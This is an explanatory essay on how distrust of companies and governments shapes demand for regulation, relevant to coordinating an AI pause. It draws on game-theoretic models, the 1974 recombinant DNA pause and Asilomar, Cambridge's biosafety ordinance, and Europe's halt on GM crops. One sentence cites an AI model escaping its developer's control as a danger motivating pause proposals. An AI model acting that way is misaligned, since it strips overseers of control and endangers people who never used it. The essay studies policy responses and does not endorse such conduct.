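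In a society where everyone is uncivic and each business does harm of 2, the average business earns 0.5 without regulation, so society loses 1.5 per person. With corrupt officials in charge, only the more productive half of owners can afford the bribe. Their businesses earn 0.75 on average, and since only half of the population runs one, the loss falls to 0.625 per person. People in this society are right to want regulation from officials they know to be corrupt, since the bribe keeps out half of the harmful businesses. As Aghion and colleagues put it, "Government is bad, but business is worse." People would like even more control than they have, because a complete ban on private business would bring the loss to zero.

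Families in the model decide how to raise their children by looking ahead to how the children will fare. Civic people do slightly better without regulation, because the model gives them a small advantage in production, while uncivic people do better under regulation, because they can pay and collect bribes. Society therefore settles into one of two equilibria. Either everyone is civic and nobody sees a need for regulation, or everyone is uncivic and voters want heavy regulation, which rewards bad behavior. In the example, voters would stop wanting regulation once about 73% of people were civic.

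Aghion and colleagues compared answers to the World Values Survey with the number of steps needed to open a business legally. In 57 countries, distrust of other people accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps. Nordic and English-speaking countries had high trust and few steps, while Mediterranean, Latin American and African countries tended to have low trust and many steps. The link remained after they allowed for income, education and population, and it also appeared when they used distrust of companies or civil servants instead. It did not hold among poor countries alone. Finland, Norway and Sweden have trusting populations but strict employment law.

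Answers from individuals are more relevant to the question about AI. Among more than 60,000 respondents, those who distrusted major companies placed themselves only about a fifth of a point closer to government responsibility on a ten-point scale. Distrust of civil servants made no clear difference. In a 2006 survey of 28 formerly communist countries, people who distrusted foreign companies were about 8 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy, and those who distrusted the government were about 3 points more likely.

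Aghion and colleagues regard these correlations as consistent with distrust causing a demand for regulation, but not as proof of it. Their evidence that regulation also affects trust comes from the collapse of communism, when governments suddenly loosened their control. Over the following decade, distrust of civil servants rose by about 12 percentage points more in formerly communist countries than in richer ones, as the model predicts. Distrust of companies and of other people also appears to have risen by more, but those differences could be due to chance. Other changes in these countries during the 1990s may also have affected distrust.

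The main limitation for safety coordination is that counting the steps needed to open a business measures the amount of regulation, but not whether it prevents harm. In the model's distrustful society, half of the harmful businesses still open. A distrustful public could quickly get an AI law that officials then enforce badly.

Voting also takes no effort in this model, like answering a pollster, whereas in the forestalling model people have to organize to get a law. To combine the two models, suppose the public expects the government to enforce only a share g of any law, so that people organize if b(g·L − t·s) is more than k. With the earlier numbers, people who believe nothing that companies promise would still campaign for a law they expected to be half enforced, since their benefit would be 10 and k is 8. If they expected 40% or less of it to be enforced, they would not.

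If the same people believed half of what companies promised, a firm could keep them quiet with an offer of 2. It would have had to offer 12 when they fully trusted the government. Distrust of the government can therefore greatly benefit a distrusted company, even if most of its critics tell pollsters that they want a law.

### Games between users, developers and regulators

Other researchers have modeled AI directly, using evolutionary game theory. Players in these games copy whoever in their group is doing better, so they need not work out the best choice in advance. The researchers calculate which behavior spreads.

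*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models a game between users, AI developers and regulators. Users choose whether to adopt an AI system, developers choose whether to build it safely, and regulators choose whether to enforce the rules. In one version, a developer gains 4 when a user adopts its system, loses 0.5 if it makes the system safe and loses 1.5 if a regulator punishes it. The regulator also gains 4 when a user adopts, for example because taxes on AI sales fund it. It loses 0.5 by enforcing the rules and another 0.5 by punishing an unsafe developer.

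The table gives the payoffs to the developer and the regulator, first when users always adopt and then when they adopt only if the regulator has a reputation for enforcing its rules.

| Developer | Regulator | Users always adopt: developer, regulator | Users adopt only if the regulator enforces: developer, regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5, 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 3.5, 4 | −0.5, 0 |
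| Unsafe | Enforces | 2.5, 3 | 2.5, 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |

If users always adopt, the regulator does better by not enforcing, whatever the developer does. Without enforcement, the developer earns 4 by being unsafe and 3.5 by being safe. A larger fine would change nothing because the regulator would not impose it. Users eventually stop adopting unsafe AI if it does them more harm than good, but they keep using it if it still benefits them on balance.

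When users look at the regulator's reputation first, a lax regulator earns nothing, so it enforces. The developer then earns 3.5 by being safe and 2.5 by being unsafe, so it complies. This fails if enforcement is too expensive. When enforcement costs 5, the regulator would lose 1 by enforcing, so it doesn't. Alalawi and colleagues think high enforcement costs are plausible for frontier AI, where an evaluator needs expensive computing power and scarce experts.

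In another version of the model, the government rewarded regulators for catching unsafe developers. This sometimes led to endless cycles in which regulators enforced the rules, developers complied, regulators relaxed because there was no one left to catch, and unsafe developers returned.

In the model, people who refuse all AI put no pressure on developers to make it safe or on regulators to enforce safety rules. A developer with no customers loses 0.5 by investing in safety and gets nothing in return, and a regulator funded by AI sales gains nothing by enforcing the rules when there are no sales. Developers comply because users reward good regulation, so distrust helps when users distinguish good regulation from bad, but general hostility does not.

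The model's assumptions are demanding, though. Users must be able to see which regulators are doing their job, and the regulator's income must depend on whether people use AI, which is not how most government agencies are funded. The model also leaves out the race between companies, as its creators acknowledge. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, gave similar payoffs to agents running on GPT-4o and Mistral Large, and the agents were less trusting and cooperative than the theory predicted. Users' conditional trust seemed on the whole to make developers and regulators behave worse, though the results varied with the language model. Such agents are poor stand-ins for real officials, but the experiment suggests that the good outcome depends on how the players reason.

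In the earlier game, trusting a system meant adopting it. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) lets users adopt a system and still check what the developer does, and it defines trust as checking less often.

Users and developers in this game meet repeatedly, for ten rounds in the main examples. Some users always adopt and never check, and some never adopt. Others check every time and stop adopting if they find the system unsafe. A more trusting user checks until the developer has behaved well three times in a row, and then checks only a quarter of the time. Against a safe developer, that user makes fewer than five checks in ten rounds on average, which saves more than half the cost of checking.

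Being safe costs the developer 0.5 per round. Suppose the official penalty for being unsafe is only 0.1. If the user never checks, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round and a safe one earns 3.5. If the user checks and leaves, the unsafe developer makes one sale in ten rounds and averages 0.39 per round. Checking by users can therefore keep developers safe even when the official penalty is too small to do so.

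Once developers are behaving well, users who never check do best, because they avoid the cost of checking. When that cost was low, this mattered little, and developers in the simulations became safe. At a cost of 0.5 per check, the population cycled as users stopped checking, developers cut corners, and users became careful again. At a cost of 1, developers became unsafe and users abandoned AI.

Bashir and colleagues found three outcomes that can last: users reject AI while developers make it unsafely, users adopt unsafe AI that still has some benefit, or users adopt safe AI. Safe AI that everyone adopts is stable only if the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the cost of safety. They conclude that governments need serious penalties and should also make AI systems easy to check, for example through audits that ordinary users can understand.

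Here the penalty applies to every unsafe developer with a customer, even if the customer never checks, so the model assumes the conscientious regulator that the 2024 game had to explain. In both games, unsafe AI harms only the people who use it. Many of the dangers that motivate proposals for a pause, such as a model escaping its developer's control, would also affect people who had never used AI. Those people can't protect themselves by checking a product or declining to buy it, so they have to rely on the other kinds of pressure.

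### What the models predict when trust falls

The predictions differ according to whom people stop trusting.

| Model | If trust in companies falls | If trust in government falls |
|---|---|---|
| Forestalling regulation | Firms offer more, until preventing a law costs them more than obeying it | Firms can offer less |
| Activist campaigns | Firms fear campaigns more and give in sooner | More activists target firms directly |
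| Shared reputation | Good conduct earns less, and an industry body's threat of expulsion weakens | No prediction |
| Regulation and distrust | People want more regulation | People go on wanting regulation, though officials may enforce it badly |
| Users, developers and regulators | Developers become safer if users respond by checking, and less safe if users reject all AI | Regulators enforce the rules if users can tell when they don't |

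The forestalling and shared-reputation models predict different effects from a mild loss of trust. In the forestalling model, firms promise more because they fear a law that a promise could still prevent. In Tirole's shared-reputation model, members of the group have less reason to behave well because outsiders treat them badly anyway. Both effects could occur in an industry at once, with companies announcing stricter safety policies while having less reason to follow them. Only someone who can check the companies' conduct could tell whether they were following those policies.

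The models also differ on how quickly an industry can regain trust. In the forestalling model, a believable inspector can restore trust at once, and the firm then offers less. In Tirole's model, a group may have to behave well for years before outsiders change their minds, and its members may not find that worth the effort. Slovic's evidence that trust is easier to lose than to gain fits Tirole's model better.

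Polls don't measure belief in particular promises, so it is hard to say where AI companies now stand. The general distrust they do record suggests that t is low for a large part of the public, but k also matters, and it depends on how well those people are organized. A company that still makes voluntary promises may think enough people believe them to hold off a law, or it may doubt that Congress will pass one.

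## The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting a piece out of one organism's DNA and joining it to another's. If they put the joined DNA into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it each time it divides and may make the protein the foreign gene encodes.

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a tumor virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course that Mertz attended, warned Berg that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the experiment.

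Three years later Berg chaired a committee that published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter in the journal *Science* asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to have guidelines drawn up, and it called for an international conference. It conceded that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

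The conference at Asilomar, California, ended the pause in February 1975. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that the participants agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers that matched its estimated risk. Physical barriers ranged from lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench to air locks and compulsory showers. Biological barriers were bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants thought some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, were too dangerous to do for the time being.

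In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based largely on these discussions, with four levels of physical containment from P1 to P4. The guidelines bound university scientists with federal grants but not industry, as The Press' *One city's concern* (1977) noted. Members of Congress introduced bills to close that gap, including one from Senator Edward Kennedy in 1977 that would have put a national commission in charge. Biologists lobbied against the bills, arguing in part that newer research made the hazards look smaller, and none became law. This outcome, which the historian Susan Wright called a "non-decision", left oversight with the scientists and their funder.

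### Why scientists kept to the pause

Many scientists protested against the Berg letter, yet the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause was easy to keep because only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people best placed to break it were among the letter's eleven signatories. These included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had done some of the first gene splicing.

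An American laboratory that broke the pause would also have had to go back to the NIH for its next grant. The biologists mostly knew one another, and Pollack's warning had been enough to end Mertz's project before any rule forbade it. In Tirole's terms, they could see each member's conduct and didn't have to judge the group as a whole. A laboratory that cheated would have gained perhaps seven months' lead in two kinds of experiment that had no commercial use yet.

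The public had little part in the 1974 pause, and the Berg letter gave only the possible hazards as its reason. In 2015, biologists who proposed a partial ban on editing the genes of human embryos, modeled on the 1974 pause, also had public trust in mind. *Trust in Science* (Guttinger, 2017) describes the ban as partly meant to show the public that scientists could restrain themselves, so that outside regulation would be unnecessary. The Berg letter is not evidence that its signatories had the same motive.

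Commercial interest soon made restraint harder. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976. Yi notes that in the race to clone the insulin gene that followed, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new safety rules. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist in the same race, feared that local rules would delay him and took key experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory. Within two or three years of Asilomar, the conditions that had made the pause easy were disappearing.

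### What Asilomar left out

Critics of Asilomar object less to its safety rules than to the questions its participants did not discuss. In Yi's summary, they argue that the participants treated a social question as a technical one and left out the people the technology might affect. The Boston-Cambridge chapter of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that grew out of the Vietnam War protests, had no representative at the conference. It wrote to the participants that scientists could not make such decisions without the public. One participant later complained that the conference had done little about the effect of big business on universities and society.

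Participants at the conference also said little about deliberate misuse. Cobb (2025) points out in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was not there. The Harvard geneticist George Church makes the same complaint about the whole 1970s debate in The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. He calls the fear of recombinant DNA both overblown and "under blown", since almost everyone talked about accidents and no one about bioterrorism.

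Asilomar's defenders can reply that its narrow agenda made agreement possible, and that accidents were the danger biologists knew how to reduce. Guttinger is skeptical of copying the model for human embryo editing but thinks it worked for recombinant DNA. Containment let scientists study the hazard without exposing anyone outside the lab, so they could later relax the rules based on evidence. The participants expected to revise the rules and warned that large-scale industrial use might cause serious problems.

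I think the defenders are right about accidents, since the rules were strict at first and biologists came to agree that most of the work was safe. But their reply doesn't cover weapons or the question of who should decide. The question of who should decide came up in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a few months after the conference's recommendations had become draft federal guidelines.

### The Cambridge dispute

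In February 1976 Harvard placed a classified advertisement in a local newspaper for a public meeting on renovating some laboratory space. The advertisement didn't mention recombinant DNA, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025). Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, which several of its own biologists thought unsafe. In June the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly, put their objections on its cover under the title "Biohazards at Harvard".

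Mayor Alfred Vellucci read the article. He had fought Harvard for years and once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. His supporters lived mainly in industrial East Cambridge, where people were used to others deciding what to build next to their homes. At the hearings he told a Harvard biochemist that as a boy he had found millions of dead fish in the Charles River, where the sewers overflowed. The distrust was mostly of the universities and predated gene splicing.

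On July 7, after a second crowded hearing, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" halt to P3 and P4 experiments, and later extended it. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that the halt did not cover the supposedly safer experiments, which had no physical barriers, and that Harvard had arranged the speakers on both sides.

The council also asked for a review board. In a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), James Sullivan, the city manager, explained how he had chosen its members. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because scientists were the ones in dispute and he doubted that he could find any who knew the subject and had not made up their minds. Instead, he appointed residents "from different walks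 of life", including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nurse, a nun who was a hospital official, an infectious disease doctor and a member of an East Cambridge neighborhood committee. Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University academic close to Science for the People, also served and later wrote a history of the controversy.

The board could hire consultants, request laboratory plans and obtain reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Like a jury, it wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". Phillip Sharp, a biologist who showed the board MIT's plans, recalled in *From Controversy to Cure*, "I think we built a relationship."

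In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's. The council made them law on February 7, by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required, among other things, that:

- P3 experiments use weakened bacteria as well as physical barriers
- laboratories check workers for escaped organisms, as far as the technology allowed, and report unusual illnesses to the city
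- each institution's safety committee include a technician and an outside member whom the city had approved
- a standing Cambridge Biohazards Committee review proposals and visit laboratories.

It banned P4 experiments. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. A similar power raised trust the most among Slovic's students, who imagined that local citizens could shut down a nuclear plant.

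### Did examining the evidence win people over?

Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* quotes praise for the board's report from both George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Meselson, who supported it. Meselson's only reservation was that the rule on weakened bacteria was stricter than necessary. In seven months, the council went from voting 5–4 for a halt to voting unanimously for the research. But *DNA Is Here to Stay*, in The Harvard Crimson, reported that Vellucci had fought for a ban and voted for the ordinance only after he lost.

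This is decent evidence that lay people can work through a technical dispute and reach a verdict that both sides respect. It's weaker evidence about distrustful people, because Sullivan had tried to pick members without fixed views. No one polled the city before and after, so it's unclear whether residents who stopped objecting trusted the board, lost interest, or accepted that the matter was settled.

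Some of them had not changed their minds. In 1980 the biotechnology company Biogen asked to open a laboratory in East Cambridge, and a former member of the review board told a hearing that she and her neighbors were "very, very frightened". She had apparently accepted university research under strict rules but saw a company making products near people's homes as a different matter, a distinction that fits O'Neill's question, "To do what?"

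The rules also hindered researchers. David Baltimore of MIT, a signatory of the Berg letter, complained to his provost that Cambridge prohibited work that the NIH allowed. Harvard's biologists had to borrow space elsewhere until their own laboratory was ready. A city committee toured that laboratory, as Chira (1978) reported in *Cambridge Biohazards Group Inspects Recently Constructed DNA Laboratory*.

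Attention soon lapsed. By 1979 the committee had lost so many members that its chair warned it could no longer enforce anything. When Biogen wrote to the city in 1980, officials discovered that a 1978 ordinance had mistakenly repealed the 1977 rules.

### Why companies came to want the rules

Biogen could have taken advantage of the mistake, since the NIH guidelines didn't bind private companies. Instead it helped the city write a new ordinance. One of its investors had warned against Cambridge, but its scientists wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. Biogen's managers also found that neighboring towns were nervous too and had no settled rules, while in Cambridge, one executive wrote, "the battle […] has been fought".

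Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees to pay for them. It refused to reapply for its permit every year, because the city could then have withdrawn permission for a building worth millions. In April 1981 the council voted 8–1 for the revised ordinance, which replaced the annual permit review with an annual inspection. Only Vellucci voted against it. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that firms would have to share the cost of enforcement staff. Biogen's conduct matches the forestalling model's prediction that a distrusted firm will pay for an inspector whom the public believes, though Biogen was also protecting itself in case the city later changed its mind.

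Another firm, the Genetics Institute, provides a rough comparison. In late 1980 it chose a site in neighboring Somerville, which had never debated recombinant DNA. One of its founders, the Harvard biologist Mark Ptashne, offered to swallow anything the laboratory made, but the roughly 200 residents who came to a meeting were not reassured. The aldermen would not issue a permit, and the company gave up the site. It then went to Boston, where Mission Hill residents, already fighting nearby hospitals over a power plant, demanded sewer monitoring. The company opened there under an ordinance much like Cambridge's, but moved to Cambridge in 1982.

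The same company made the same offer in both cities within about a year and had an easier time in the one that had already had its public debate. Other differences could explain some of this. Cambridge had universities that attracted firms and an empty site cleared for a NASA center that never came, and it needed the taxes. When Biogen applied to expand in 1982, no residents came to object. Vellucci privately told the Genetics Institute's chief executive that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company in the city.

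An accident tested the arrangement in June 1982, when a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink. The company's president had to answer to city officials and take samples from the sewers, but the pilot plant opened the next year. Based on Slovic's asymmetry, one would have expected a worse outcome. The damage may have been limited because Cambridge already had officials whose job was to ask questions about this kind of work.

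Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that Cambridge's biosafety ordinance, then the most restrictive in the United States, ended up keeping the biotechnology industry in the city. Scheffler attributes this partly to lenders. Companies needed bank loans to build laboratories, and lenders treated public opposition as a financial risk, so they asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had been through its review. The state's biotechnology trade association later urged other towns to copy the ordinance. By 2024, about 90 communities in the Boston area had rules of their own. The state's highest court had made such rules legally more secure in the 1980s, when it held in a case about chemical weapons research that federal law did not override stricter local health regulations.

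Some companies tried to avoid regulation. Genentech set up in South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for regulation, and the biotechnology firm Cetus put its recombinant DNA work in Emeryville instead of neighboring Berkeley. When Emeryville passed rules anyway, Cetus stayed and hoped that the town wouldn't enforce them. Even in Massachusetts, two-thirds of the companies in a 1990 survey worried that local rules would get in their way. Firms seem to have wanted regulation where they had strong reasons to stay and expected opposition whatever they did.

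The Cambridge committee outlasted the controversy. According to the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023), recent complaints about laboratories in the city concern noise, light, parking and housing, and residents "feel protected by the process". The department runs that process, so the nature of the complaints is stronger evidence than its opinion. The old fear persists elsewhere in the area. In 2022, some opponents of a plan to put laboratories on a former racetrack in Revere, north of Boston, cited the theory that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory.

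## Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops, 1998 to 2004

The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops between April 1998 and May 2004. Scientists make GM crops by inserting genes into plants, for instance to help them survive weedkiller or kill insects. The techniques grew out of the work biologists paused in 1974. While that pause stopped experiments, Europe's halt kept companies from bringing finished products to market. No law imposed the halt, and the EU later denied before a trade tribunal that it had existed.

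### How Europeans lost trust in food regulators

In March 1996 the British government announced that ten people had developed Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, probably through exposure to "mad cow disease" (BSE) in cattle. British officials had insisted for years that BSE was no danger to people, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, had believed them and not restricted sales of British beef. The Commission now banned exports of that beef and ordered a mass slaughter of cattle. The political scientist David Vogel writes in *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* that it is "impossible to exaggerate" how much this failure affected European attitudes to GM food.

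Later that year American exporters shipped their first GM soybeans to Europe. These made up about 2% of the US harvest, but the exporters did not separate them from the rest, and Monsanto, the American company that developed the GM seeds, chose not to label them. The EU had approved the imports, but more than half of processed foods contained soy, and shoppers could not tell whether it was modified. European retailers demanded separate shipments, and Unilever's German division canceled an order for 650,000 metric tons unless the sellers could guarantee that none of it was modified. BSE and modified soy were biologically unrelated, but the officials vouching for the soy belonged to the same institutions that had vouched for the beef.

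Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Prince Charles campaigned against what British newspapers called "Frankenstein foods". Iceland, a British frozen-food chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced that it would sell products free of GM soy, and Sainsbury's and other supermarkets followed. George Gaskell, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, wrote that the supermarkets acted mainly to protect their competitive position. In *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (2000), he reported that people in his focus groups took the withdrawals as proof that they had been right to worry. A typical comment was "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us." In Baron's models of activism, a campaigner has to win concessions firm by firm, but here competition spread the first concession to the rest of the industry,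 and each withdrawal made the product look more dangerous.

Monsanto tried to win people over in 1998 with a $1.6 million advertising campaign in Britain and France. The share of British consumers with a negative opinion of GM products rose from 44% before the campaign to 51% after it, although hostile newspaper coverage in the same months may have contributed more to the rise. In February 1999 the pollster MORI found that most Britons did not trust the government to tell the truth about food safety, according to Farmers Weekly's *Government not trusted on food safety* (1999). Yet 86% had confidence in the food they ate, so they seem to have distrusted the government more than the food itself.

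### How the halt worked

Under a 1990 directive, a company that wanted to sell a GM crop applied to one national government, and the other governments could object. If they did, approval normally needed a qualified majority in a vote weighted roughly by population. A government could also provisionally ban an approved product if it had good reason to think it risky.

The EU's environment ministers met in Luxembourg on 24 and 25 June 1999 to revise this directive, having approved nothing for over a year. They talked for more than 20 hours and rejected French and Greek calls for a moratorium (BioCentury, *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals*, 1999). Michael Meacher, a British minister, told Parliament that the Council's lawyers had advised that a moratorium suspending the existing law was not possible (Hansard, 1999). Britain did not support a suspension and wanted to strengthen the directive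 quickly instead.

Twelve of the 15 governments then stated their own positions in two declarations, which the Danish parliament's EU information office has republished as *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999). Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg pledged to have new authorizations suspended until the EU adopted rules for labeling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden said they would authorize nothing "until it is demonstrated that there is no adverse effect" on health or the environment. Both groups cited the need to restore public and market trust, a reason that those who impose a pause rarely put in writing.

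The five governments had 30 of the Council's 87 votes, and 26 were enough to block a qualified majority. They could therefore maintain the halt without a treaty, penalties or Britain's agreement. The German environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, told reporters that this would be a moratorium in practice, although ministers could not legally use the word, according to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999).

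The Commission could still have approved products when the governments were deadlocked, but it held back. It had used this power in December 1996 to approve a GM maize that only the French government supported, and the European Parliament had then called on it to suspend the decision. The environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, wanted to restart approvals by applying the revised rules before they became law. David Bowe, who was steering the revision through the Parliament, warned that approving crops before then would be extremely unpopular, the journalist Simon Coss reported.

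The revised directive passed in 2001 and took effect in October 2002. It required companies to assess indirect and delayed effects as well as immediate ones and to monitor their crops after release, and it limited approvals to ten years. The halt continued because the EU had not yet adopted the rules on labeling and traceability. It adopted them in September 2003 and applied them from April 2004. Food with more than 0.9% GM material in an ingredient now needed a label, even if processing had destroyed the modified DNA, and businesses had to keep records that let officials trace a product to its source. In May 2004, with the governments deadlocked again, the Commission approved imports of an insect-resistant sweet corn, the first approval in six years.

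### Did distrust of regulators drive the opposition?

Many scientists and companies thought Europeans opposed GM food because they did not understand it. Gaskell and colleagues tested this in *Worlds Apart?*, published in *Science* in 1999, by comparing a 1996 survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 European countries with a 1997 American survey. Americans knew less of the textbook science but were more supportive of GM food and of the authorities that regulated it, as The Irish Times reported in *Americans are `more positive' about GM foods than Europeans*. European newspapers had carried more stories about food biotechnology than the Washington Post and were generally more positive, so hostile reporting doesn't explain the difference either. Gaskell thought food scares, especially BSE, had probably made Europeans more sensitive to weak regulation.

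The 1996 survey was part of the Commission-funded Eurobarometer series. The 1999 round questioned 16,082 people in the 15 EU countries. Gaskell sorted the answers about GM food into common patterns and found that opponents, who thought it useless, risky and immoral, had risen from 39% to 53%. Those percentages leave out everyone whose answers were incomplete or fitted no common pattern, more than half the sample in 1999. As a share of all respondents, opponents rose only from 20% to 24%, while supporters fell further, from 32% to 21%.

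Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, used the 1999 answers to separate trust from knowledge. They measured trust by whether people thought government, industry and shops were doing a good or bad job on biotechnology. They measured knowledge with a ten-question quiz, with items such as whether only modified tomatoes contain genes. Among people who saw benefits in GM food, each step up the trust scale raised the odds of seeing no risk by about 50%, after allowing for knowledge, education, gender and general optimism about technology. Among people who saw risks, each step lowered the odds of seeing no benefits by about 20%.

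So trust mattered even among people with the same level of knowledge. But the measure of trust is imperfect, because someone who already dislikes GM food will probably say that the government is doing a bad job on biotechnology. Some of the link may therefore come from opinion shaping trust.

Gaskell and colleagues also concluded that a lack of perceived benefit mattered more than fear in opposition to GM food. About 62% of respondents saw risks and no benefits, and 83% of that group opposed GM food. Of the 18% who saw both risks and benefits, 52% supported it. The public was very positive about GM medicines, even though the same distrusted governments regulated them. The first GM crops mainly saved farmers money, and people in the focus groups asked why anyone needed them when the shops were full.

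Consumer survey figures that Vogel collected show that mad cow disease also does not fully explain the gap between the two continents.

| Percentage who saw a serious danger | 1995, genetic engineering as a health hazard | Late 1990s, genetic modification in food |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 85 | 65 |
| Austria | 60 | 69 |
| Germany | 57 | 50 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 39 |
| United States | 21 | 14 |

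The gap was already wide before the British announcement of 1996, and Britain, the country with the most BSE, was less worried than Sweden or Austria. The questions differed, so small changes between the columns mean little. Vogel reports that strong opposition in Britain rose from 29% to 40% between 1996 and 1998, which does fit his account. Most likely, BSE hardened opinion and made it politically risky to ignore in countries where many people already saw little point in GM food.

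In a 2002 Eurobarometer survey of about 16,500 people, around 70% trusted doctors, university scientists and consumer organizations on biotechnology, around 55% trusted the Commission, and fewer than half trusted their own government or industry, according to CORDIS's *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU*. People who distrusted both companies and governments demanded more regulation from those governments, much as in the model of Aghion and colleagues.

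### Two sets of rules and a trade dispute

American regulators had decided in the 1980s that existing laws were enough, and that they should judge a crop by its properties rather than by how it was produced. The Food and Drug Administration therefore did not require labels on GM food. By about 2000 the US Department of Agriculture had approved 50 GM crops, while the EU had approved nine.

Vogel doubts that culture or protectionism explains the split. He points out that in the 1970s Americans were more distrustful than Europeans, and their regulators banned pesticides that Britain allowed and took years longer to approve new drugs. Protectionism is also an unlikely explanation, because Europe grew little soy of its own and its farmers fed American soy to their animals. The main French farmers' union supported GM maize, and the halt also hurt European seed companies such as Novartis.

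Americans trusted GM food partly because most didn't know that supermarkets sold it. In August 1999 only 33% knew, although by one estimate about 60% of groceries came from GM seed. Earlier that year, 81% had said in a *Time* poll that they wanted mandatory labels. Americans might not have stayed calm if American companies had labeled their products in 1996, as many Europeans wanted.

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health lets countries set strict rules, but they must base them on a risk assessment and complete approvals without undue delay. The panel published its ruling in September 2006, and WTO (2006) summarizes its three main findings:

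- The EU had applied a general moratorium in practice between June 1999 and August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel, and had caused undue delay.
- Approvals had taken too long for 24 of the 27 individual products at issue.
- National governments that banned products the EU had already approved had not based the bans on a proper risk assessment.

On the national bans, the panel also found that there was enough evidence to carry out a risk assessment, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. Governments therefore could not defend the bans as provisional measures taken while the science was unclear.

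The complainants' victory was limited. The panel rejected their argument that the moratorium itself broke the rule on risk assessment, because it considered the moratorium a decision about procedure. *From 800 pages to 1* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2006), which discussed the draft ruling, noted that the panel also avoided examining whether GM products were safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale. The ruling came two years after approvals had restarted, and it left the 2001 directive and the labeling rules in place.

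### Did the halt follow the evidence on risk?

The halt did not follow the evidence closely. It held up pending products whatever their assessors had found, while the soy and maize that the EU had approved earlier remained legal to import. According to the panel's full report, WTO's *European Communities* (2006), Canada's lawyers argued that the EU was demanding zero risk from pending products while accepting some risk from similar ones already on sale. They added that when Austria, France, Greece and Italy banned approved crops, the EU's own scientific committees reviewed the reasons and rejected them every time.

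Europe's governments still had a reasonable precautionary argument. With BSE, officials had treated a lack of proof of harm as proof of safety. The 1990 directive rested on a similar assumption, since it required no precautions once a product was on the market. The environmental effects were also uncertain. A month before the Luxembourg meeting, researchers at Cornell University reported in *Nature* that a GM maize could kill monarch butterfly larvae in the laboratory. In 2000 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the safety of the GM foods then on sale, but it recommended studies of long-term consumption and closer oversight of virus-resistant crops. The new rules filled a real gap, because monitoring and traceability would let officials find and withdraw a product if harm appeared later.

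The governments behind the halt set different conditions for ending it. The five asked for rules that the EU could write, and it eventually wrote them. The seven asked for a demonstration of no adverse effect, which no crop could meet if officials read it literally. Much of the public may have wanted something else. *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'*, in The Wilson Quarterly, quotes Germany's foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, as saying, "It does not matter what research shows; they just do not want it." If that was right, no evidence about risk could have ended the pause. But PABE, an EU-funded study, listed the idea that people demand "zero risk" among several myths. It urged officials to be open about uncertainty and to discuss whether an innovation was needed at all.

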